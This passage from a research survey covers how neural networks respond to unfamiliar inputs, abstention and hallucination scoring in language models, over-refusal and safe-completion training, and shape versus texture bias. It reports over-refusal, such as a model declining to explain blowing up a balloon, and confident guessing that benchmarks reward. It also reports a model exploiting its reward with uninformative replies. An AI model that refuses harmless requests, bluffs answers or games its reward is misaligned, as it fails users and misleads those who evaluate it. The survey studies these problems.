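Kang and colleagues also proved that features can fade in this way, under conditions rather different from those in their experiments. The theorem covers fully connected networks without biases, made of ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. It assumes two classes, inputs of limited size, an exponential loss, a network that fits every training example, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

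Under these conditions, each layer of a very deep and wide network responds almost only to a single direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along that direction in even one layer, the network's output is close to zero.

Kang and colleagues think noisy images probably do miss it, because training never adjusts the weights to suit such images. Their measurements support this, but the theorem doesn't prove it. They also analysed a network whose only bias is in the final layer. That bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes, so it matches the constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. The theory doesn't cover squared error on predicted rewards, so only the experiments support the explanation for the network that abstains.

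### Inputs that make a network more confident

Kang and colleagues report two clear exceptions. They altered images of handwritten digits with a standard method for making a network fail, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The features of these adversarial images were larger than those of the originals in every layer, and the outputs were further from the constant solution. The method probably aligns features with the weights, which is the opposite of what random noise does.

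Networks that estimated age from photographs of faces were the other exception. Blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant solution, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Whether noise weakens the evidence for a category therefore depends on whether it resembles features the network has learned.

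The cat-and-dog networks may be another exception. Dogs were weighted 256 to 1, so the constant solution was "dog" with probability 256/257, yet those networks classified nearly all noise as "cat".

Earlier work had led many researchers to expect classifiers to make confident errors on strange inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as almost any input is scaled up, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so once the scaled input enters one, the differences between the class scores keep growing linearly with the input's size.

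The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of unusual input. Multiplying an input by ten increases its length without changing its direction. The kind of noise Kang and colleagues used mostly changes the direction of the features, and their theorem assumes that inputs are not very large.

Pixels also have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. But their experiments found high confidence within that range too. They multiplied random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of about 8, and then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of these images.

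They also measured average confidence on several kinds of image, for an ordinary network and for one trained on noise images with a penalty for confidence.

| Images | Ordinary network | Also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 |
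| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The ordinary network was less confident on plain noise than on test photographs, as Kang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. But its confidence on noise was still 0.825, far above the constant solution of 0.100, and it would have labelled some of the noise even with the 80% rule. The penalty lowered confidence on noise to the constant solution without raising the error rate on the test photographs, but it barely lowered confidence on photographs of other classes.

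Another remedy changes the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability provably exceeds that of every other class for inputs far from the training data. The extra class works like a built-in option to abstain and doesn't rely on the features becoming weaker.

Later work shows how much depends on the architecture. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer separately for each input, keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network within a fixed limit, however extreme the input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Their small test networks behaved the same way, but an output within the limit can still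 be far from the constant solution.

Unlimited growth also occurs in networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference*. The network's error kept growing in both directions, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

### Larger models

In larger models, unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features only in some cases. The clearest evidence about features comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which examined 44 image classifiers trained for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of them far larger and more accurate than the networks of 2023. In most of the models whose features were measured, artificial images such as noise produced small features. But natural photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes often produced larger features than familiar photographs did. Müller and Hein conclude that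 the earlier finding does not hold in general.

This weakens the explanation for natural images but doesn't completely refute it. Müller and Hein measured the length of the feature vector just before the final layer. Kang and colleagues measured mainly the part that remains after multiplication by the weights, and a long feature vector can still align poorly with those weights. The unfamiliar images also differed. Kang and colleagues used sketches and noisy photographs that still belonged to one of the classes, while Müller and Hein used photographs that belonged to none.

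Measuring confidence tests more directly whether a threshold would work. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that each model accepts 95% of familiar photographs. Müller and Hein's 44 models would also accept, on average, 59% of the unfamiliar photographs in NINCO, a collection from which researchers had removed anything belonging to an ImageNet class. The best model would accept 29%. Confidence is therefore lower on unfamiliar images, but it overlaps too much with confidence on familiar ones to be a dependable reason to abstain.

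Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, show a similarly weak effect. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions about images with 19 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the possible answers, from 0 (all on one answer) to 1 (equal for every answer).

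Across all cases, the score rose by about 0.03 on average, whereas it should have risen substantially if damage drove these models towards a blind guess. The average rise was 0.106 where the damage turned a correct answer into a wrong one, 0.029 where the answer stayed correct, and 0.012 where the model had been wrong from the start. In some cases the models became more confident as their answers went from right to wrong. Sui and colleagues had chosen questions whose answers tended to change when the image was damaged, so a lack of damaging images can't explain the small effect. But the optimal constant solution isn't obvious for a model trained on a huge mixture of text and images, and an even spread over the options is only a guess at it.

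The confidence a model states in words may fall even less. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models, on images with increasing noise, blur or compression. On easy questions, accuracy fell slightly while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. In one case, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it reported nothing unusual about the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

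The three models sometimes refused to answer when the damage was severe, and GPT-4V refused far more often than the others on blurred images. This looks like the reward predictor's behaviour, but the cause is unclear because developers trained these models in several stages with objectives they haven't fully published. None of these later studies repeated Kang and colleagues' central experiment, which used the same images and payoffs to train one network to predict rewards and another to name the class. It is still unknown whether a reward for abstaining would have the same effect on a large vision-language model.

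## Language models scored on doubtful questions and requests

Several groups have changed the reward for abstaining in text-only models. Such a model isn't built as a classifier, but it still has to choose between answering a question and abstaining, for instance by writing "I don't know". If a request might be dangerous, the model has to choose between complying and refusing.

### Why guessing pays

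A hallucination is a false but plausible statement from a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how people score the models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave a little.

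Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than $t$ sure, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is above $t$. The 80% threshold for the noisy images is the same rule with a penalty of 4. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but the formula gives 3.)

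Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 60. On average, it gets 54 right and 46 wrong if it answers everything, and 36 right and 4 wrong if it answers only the first 40.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold $t$ | Score for answering all 100 | Score for answering only the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 32 |
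| 3 | 0.75 | −84 | 24 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −360 | 0 |

The model has the same knowledge in both columns. Ordinary grading, in the first row, favours the version that makes 46 errors over the version that makes 4.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

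### Where the doubtful questions come from

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model cannot avoid the need to abstain by being right about everything, at least after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text. They show that generating true statements is at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or erroneous.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Half of the examples in the classification task are valid statements, as common as they are in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a statement "valid" if it would generate that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. The theorem is

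$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of examples it misclassifies. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the cut-off.

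The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two tasks. If the model wrongly accepts an error, that error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the classification examples, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is over twice as much. If the model wrongly rejects valid statements, a lot of the training text lies below the cut-off, and a calibrated model must generate about as much text there. The valid statements below the cut-off have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, so the rest of the text generated there must be errors.

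For example, a model that had no chance to learn a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, though one date is valid and the other 364 are errors. That probability is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the examples. No date is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

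A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model has a $\delta$ of 1 if the training text always gives a date. Pretraining discourages this behavior because its objective, cross-entropy, pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later stages of training have other objectives and can undo this calibration. This is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, denies that hallucinations are inevitable.

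Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong.

Besides missing facts, ambiguity can come from a model's encoding, which may discard part of the input. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from the previous two. If a sentence about a woman and a sentence about a man both reach "out of", such a model can't do better than chance at choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". No penalty for errors would recover the start of the sentence, because the encoding has already lost it.

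### Stating the penalty in the question

The *Nature* version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment. It tests four leading models of late 2025 on the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with the scoring rule in the question. The table shows average scores when each error loses 1 point.

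| Model | Rule hidden | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Nobody retrained these models between the two columns, so their stored knowledge was the same. The threshold also moved the other way when models were told that abstaining would earn nothing. Under that instruction, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 37% to 46%, presumably because it guessed on questions it would otherwise have skipped and some of the guesses were right.

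The adjustment was too small, though. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. The scores alone don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or paid too little attention to the stated penalty.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the scoring rule was hidden, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated and the penalty was 1, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

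The claim that grading makes models guess rests on the plausible argument that developers select data, methods and models by their test scores. The experiment didn't involve training a model under two scoring rules and comparing the results. The direct evidence comes instead from studies that changed the training itself.

### How fine-tuning sets the answer to unfamiliar questions

Katie Kang, who led the experiments with noisy images, had already found a related pattern in language models. The image networks learned from scratch, and their outputs drifted towards the optimal constant solution for the whole training set. A language model is also fine-tuned, which means it learns how to respond from a much smaller set of examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that, when a question is unfamiliar, the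 model falls back on the best blind guess for only the unfamiliar examples in that smaller set.

For trivia questions, the researchers measured familiarity before fine-tuning by sampling 12 answers from Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and counting how many were wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model that differed only in how their training examples were labelled.

One test used two models, each trained on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first model's training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, half were B and half were C. On new questions, both models favoured the right letter when the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

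For the trivia questions, Kang and colleagues made three training sets. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained with unfamiliar questions labeled "I don't know" gave that response instead. The third set had just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and the model trained on it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The effect therefore depended on which examples had the label, and the second model could only have learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions if its encoding already distinguished them from familiar ones.

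They also changed the reward. A right answer earned 2 and a wrong one cost 3, and abstaining either cost 3 or cost nothing. A blind guess among four letters earns on average

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As expected, the first reward produced random guesses on unfamiliar questions and the second produced abstentions.

The same problem can affect the reward. Developers often train a second model, a reward model, to judge responses when checking each one by hand would take too long. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model tended to rate unfamiliar false answers as true if all the unfamiliar examples in its training set were true. Training a language model with such a reward model can reward hallucinations, so they recommend reward models that err towards low scores on unfamiliar material.

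### Raising the reward for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining in smaller steps. They trained two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If abstaining earns $r$, an ideal learner should answer when its probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p - (1-p) > r$, or $p > (1+r)/2$.

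| Reward for abstaining | Ideal threshold | Qwen abstained | Qwen right when it answered | Granite abstained | Granite right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 61% | 0% | 49% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 6.5% | 64% | 7% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 67% | 78% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 41% | 82% | 100% | – |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend is clear for both models. The first row is what the formula predicts, since even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

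In the last row, Granite abstained on every question and earned 0.3 per question. It would have earned about 0.32 if it had kept its behaviour from the row above, where it answered 15% of questions correctly and 6% wrongly and abstained on the rest. The difference is only about 0.02, which may be why training converged on a policy that abstains regardless of the question.

A reward can also have no effect. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that a model already sometimes produces, but the original Granite model wrote "I don't know" on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems. There was almost no abstaining to strengthen, and the model trained with a reward of −0.25 never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples of abstaining. In one version, they relabelled a random 30% of the exam questions "I don't know". After reinforcement learning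 with a reward of −0.25, Granite abstained on 21% of the medical questions but was right on only 49% of the rest, hardly better than the original model's 48%. This fits Kang and colleagues' result with random labels.

On the mathematics problems, relabelling only the questions that the model had got wrong left more wrong answers and fewer right ones than the random version, although it should have worked better. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels, because about 60% of the model's responses were "I don't know" after this fine-tuning, compared with about 30% in the random version. Kang and colleagues had kept the number of labels equal, so their comparison is fairer.

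### Changed knowledge or a changed threshold?

A model may give fewer wrong answers because it has learned more or because it answers fewer questions. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* by testing the same model twice, once with permission to abstain and once with an instruction to give its best guess.

During training, a program compared each response with documents from the web and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained Qwen3-8B model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions. These figures imply that right answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions, so nearly all the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. On GPQA,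 a multiple-choice science test, the model abstained on 27.5% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy hardly changed, going from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. It had learned to leave out answers that were probably wrong, without gaining or losing many facts.

The reward doesn't explain where the new threshold ended up. "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it always earns 1, while an answer earns 1 only if it is right. A model trained only to maximise this reward should never answer unless it was certain. Chen and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and stopped training early if its score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%, which kept it from going that far. When the penalty was too weak, the model exploited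 the reward by writing very short, uninformative responses. The effect of the stated objective depended on a setting unrelated to how serious an error is, as it did with class weights and L2 regularisation in the cat-and-dog networks.

Unchanged factual knowledge also doesn't prove that only the model's threshold for answering moved. To abstain on the right questions, the model needs an internal signal that an answer is likely to be wrong. The original model answered about nine questions in ten, so its behaviour is weak evidence of whether it already had that signal.

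Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a sign inside ten finished models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, without varying any reward. They gave the models answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as reading exercises whose text doesn't contain the answer. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the model's highest score for a word that begins an answer with its highest score for a word that begins an abstention. The higher of the two matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

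The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models did carry information about whether a question could be answered. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. The components that favoured abstaining tended to be in later layers than those that favoured answering, and were often too weak to outweigh them.

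Amplifying each group changes only the threshold. The last two columns give $d'$ and $c$, calculated from the average error rates by counting an answer as a "yes".

| Components amplified | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Those favouring answers | 21.0% | 41.8% | 1.01 | −0.30 |
| Those favouring abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% | 1.07 | 0.32 |

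The criterion moves a long way in both directions, while sensitivity barely changes. A developer who strengthened only one of these groups would exchange one kind of error for the other.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to take the contributions of these components as separate inputs and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preference, and it cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A better threshold can't fully explain the improvement, because the chance that a random answerable question scored higher than a random unanswerable one also rose, from 0.78 to 0.86, and that measure doesn't depend on any threshold. So the models also give the wrong weights to the cues they have. However, the small network learned from labelled questions of the same kinds as those in the test, and its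 advantage in accuracy shrank to 6.9 points on two unfamiliar collections.

These results suggest that rewarding abstention mainly set a threshold for answering, at least in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the facts stayed the same. It is unclear whether training also improved the cue weighting, because they didn't measure how well the original model could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, which differ from questions whose answer exists but isn't in the model.

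### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Developers also train models to refuse requests for dangerous help. A model that refuses too rarely can do harm, but models can also refuse ordinary questions, a problem researchers call over-refusal.

*XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, was an early test of over-refusal. It contains safe requests that look like unsafe ones, and several leading models of the time refused many of them. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one version of Llama 2 called the question "not meaningful" and didn't answer it.

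Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Like the mushroom app's fault, this is a fault in cue weighting. "Blow up" predicted harm well enough in training, and the model gave it too much weight compared with "balloon". A low threshold would instead increase refusals of every doubtful request. Röttger and colleagues also tried system prompts, general instructions that a developer places before the conversation. These changed how often models refused, but did not consistently ensure safety without over-refusal. We would expect this if the fault lay in the cues, because a general instruction to be more or less careful mostly moves the threshold.

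### Scoring the response instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to treat every request as either safe or unsafe, and to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. Neither response suits dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as many questions about biology or computer security. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI changed this approach for GPT-5. They found that o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, could fully answer one wording of a request and refuse another that asked for the same information.

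The new method, safe-completion training, scores what the model writes. For each response, one reward model gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, which is lower for more serious violations of OpenAI's policy. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. A response can count as helpful because it does what the user asked, or because it explains a refusal and offers useful alternatives. The reward is the product

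$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a request could come from a student or from someone with bad intentions, and a full answer would be dangerous. The rewards might be as follows (the scores are invented).

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
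| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The general explanation scores highest, and the model doesn't first have to decide which kind of person is asking. This third option works rather like abstention in the image experiments. But under OpenAI's policy, the model should still refuse someone who states a clear wish to do harm, even if the information is general.

As a side effect of multiplying the scores, a fully helpful response with a minor violation, say $s = 0.7$, would earn 0.7 and beat the safe explanation in the table. The reward therefore discourages serious violations more strongly than minor ones.

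Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model classified each request as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded four responses to it. The researchers compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

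GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so these gains can't all be due to the new reward. In the controlled pair, which is better evidence, safe-completion training also improved safety on dual-use requests, while safety on benign and malicious ones stayed about the same. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, which would fit a reward with light penalties for small violations.

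The unsafe responses from the experimental model with the new training tended to be less harmful. The same was true of GPT-5 Thinking. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

On malicious requests, the controlled model with safe-completion training scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. But the scale gives a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal with safety advice a 2, so a good part of this gain follows almost directly from rewarding the model for explaining its refusals. Each model's average also leaves out its unsafe responses, so the two averages don't cover exactly the same cases.

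Human reviewers provide a partial check, because they applied their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's policy. They compared responses to 2,000 requests, all about illegal behaviour.

| Comparison | Training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

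The controlled pair differed slightly in safety and greatly in helpfulness. The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from a better reward and how much from a different line between safe and unsafe, because OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity at the same time. The test used to be whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the response would make harm materially easier. Some general answers that used to count as violations are now allowed. A model can therefore refuse less often because its developer has changed the categories, even if it encodes the request and weights the cues exactly as before.

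The study also gives no direct figure for over-refusal, because Yuan and colleagues report average helpfulness and not how often either model refused a harmless request. Helpfulness on benign requests rose slightly in the controlled pair, but either fewer refusals or fuller answers could explain the rise. On the biology requests, the controlled model with the new training was about half a point more helpful at the same level of safety. Some of those requests only looked dangerous, but the average combines them with the risky ones, so it isn't an over-refusal rate either.

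Some later work still keeps the line between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to leave the model's decision to refuse unchanged and alter only what it writes afterwards, so that the user gets an explanation and a constructive alternative. If this works as intended, the model would still refuse a harmless question that it mistakes for a harmful one, but the refusal would be more useful.

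## A cat's shape with an elephant's skin: learning to label against learning to model images

A request to blow up a balloon contains one cue that suggests harm and another that doesn't. Vision researchers deliberately create similar conflicts in images that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. They can use these images to test whether a network that learns what images look like assigns different labels from a network that only learns to label.

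### Making the images and counting the labels

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. The images came from 16 everyday categories, and four standard networks classified all of them correctly. The researchers then paired photographs with textures and combined each pair by style transfer, which uses the inner layers of a trained network. The layers' responses at each place in an image represent its content, and the correlations between those responses across the whole image represent its style. A program adjusts a new image until its content matches that of a cat photograph, for example, and its style matches that of elephant skin.

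The result is a cue-conflict image. A ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a 71% probability of showing a tabby cat. It gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and the next most probable labels were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

Shape bias is the share of images classified by shape, among those classified by either shape or texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

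Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a standard ResNet-50 on 1,200 of these images. Going by their percentages, it labelled about 140 by shape, 580 by texture and 480 as something else. The shape bias leaves out those 480 images, so it is 140/(140 + 580), or about 19%.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed each image to people for 0.3 seconds, asked them to click on one of 16 icons, and told them there was no right or wrong answer. People's shape bias was 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

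### The same objective on different images

Texture is enough to classify much of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a BagNet, a network that combines evidence from small patches without using their arrangement. With patches of at most 9 × 9 pixels, it had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network trained to name the class can therefore label many photographs correctly by this measure without recognising an outline.

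The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. The BagNet trained on these images got only 10.0% right by the same measure. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, although its objective was still to name the class. So learning to label leads a network to use whatever cues predict the labels in its training images, and these aren't always textures.

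Hermann and colleagues varied the objective instead. They trained networks on several tasks that need no labels, froze the convolutional layers, and trained new final layers to name ImageNet classes. In one task, the network learned to identify an image's orientation. In two others, Exemplar and SimCLR, it learned to give altered copies of a photograph similar features. In another, BigBiGAN, it learned to generate images. The table shows the results for the ResNet-50 architecture.

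| Training objective | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the class | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% |
| Detecting rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Naming the class, with SimCLR's alterations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% |

The objective clearly matters, but the last row makes it hard to attribute SimCLR's shape bias to its objective. SimCLR distorts colours, blurs photographs and crops them at random during training. A network that learned to name classes from photographs altered in the same way had a slightly higher shape bias than SimCLR. The rotation result is also less impressive than it looks. That network's shape bias rose because it labelled far fewer images by texture than the ordinary network did, while it labelled hardly any more by shape.

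Altering the training images, known as data augmentation, had a larger effect. The usual method crops each photograph to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of it, so the network often can't see the object's outline. Hermann and colleagues kept at least 64% of each photograph and added strong colour distortion, blur and noise. Together with longer training, these changes raised shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, though the objective was still to name the class. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also alters the training images, in a sequence modelled on how human vision develops.

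*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about eight networks trained without labels, most of which had a strong texture bias. The SimCLR versions were less biased than the others, but no less biased than Inception-V3, which was trained on labels. The study didn't determine whether SimCLR's objective or its augmentation reduced the bias, but the last row of the table suggests it was the augmentation.

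Texture-biased networks can still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the inner layers of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, these classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, where guessing would get 6.25%. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape was harder to identify from the layers after these. Much of the bias therefore comes from how the networks weight the two cues, although the final layers also discard some of the shape information.

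### Turning an image generator into a classifier

Networks trained to label images are discriminative, meaning they learn $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$. A generative model learns how probable the images themselves are. If it can estimate $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of an image given a label, it can also classify an image by choosing the label that makes that image most probable.

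Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, did this with three text-to-image models. Two, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image of a dog with the texture of a clock, the researchers added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", then with the same prompt for each of the other categories. They chose the category whose reconstructions came closest to the original. The third model, Parti, generates a picture piece by piece and gives $p(x\mid y)$ directly.

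Imagen's shape bias was 99%, Stable Diffusion's 93% and Parti's 92%, though none of them had been trained to classify. Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the generative objective, because almost everything else about the models differed too. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models had different sizes, training data, image resolutions and language components, and that no single factor can explain the differences between them. Scores also varied a lot among the discriminative networks. ViT-22B, a very large one trained on 4 billion images, reached 87%. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, scored 80% with one text prompt per category and 57% with 80 prompts per category, without retraining.

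One of their experiments also counts against the objective as the main cause. They trained a ResNet-50 to name classes, with no generative objective, but added the kind of noise used to train diffusion models. This noise hides fine texture more than it hides outlines. With it in both the training and the test images, the network's shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, while its average accuracy on 17 sets of altered images fell from 56% to 43%.

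### One network, eleven objectives

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed most of these differences. They used joint energy-based models (JEMs), in which the same network does both jobs. For an image $x$, the network produces a score, or logit, $f(x)[y]$ for each label $y$. The "energy" in the name is this score with its sign reversed, so a label that fits the image well has low energy. The scores give both probabilities:

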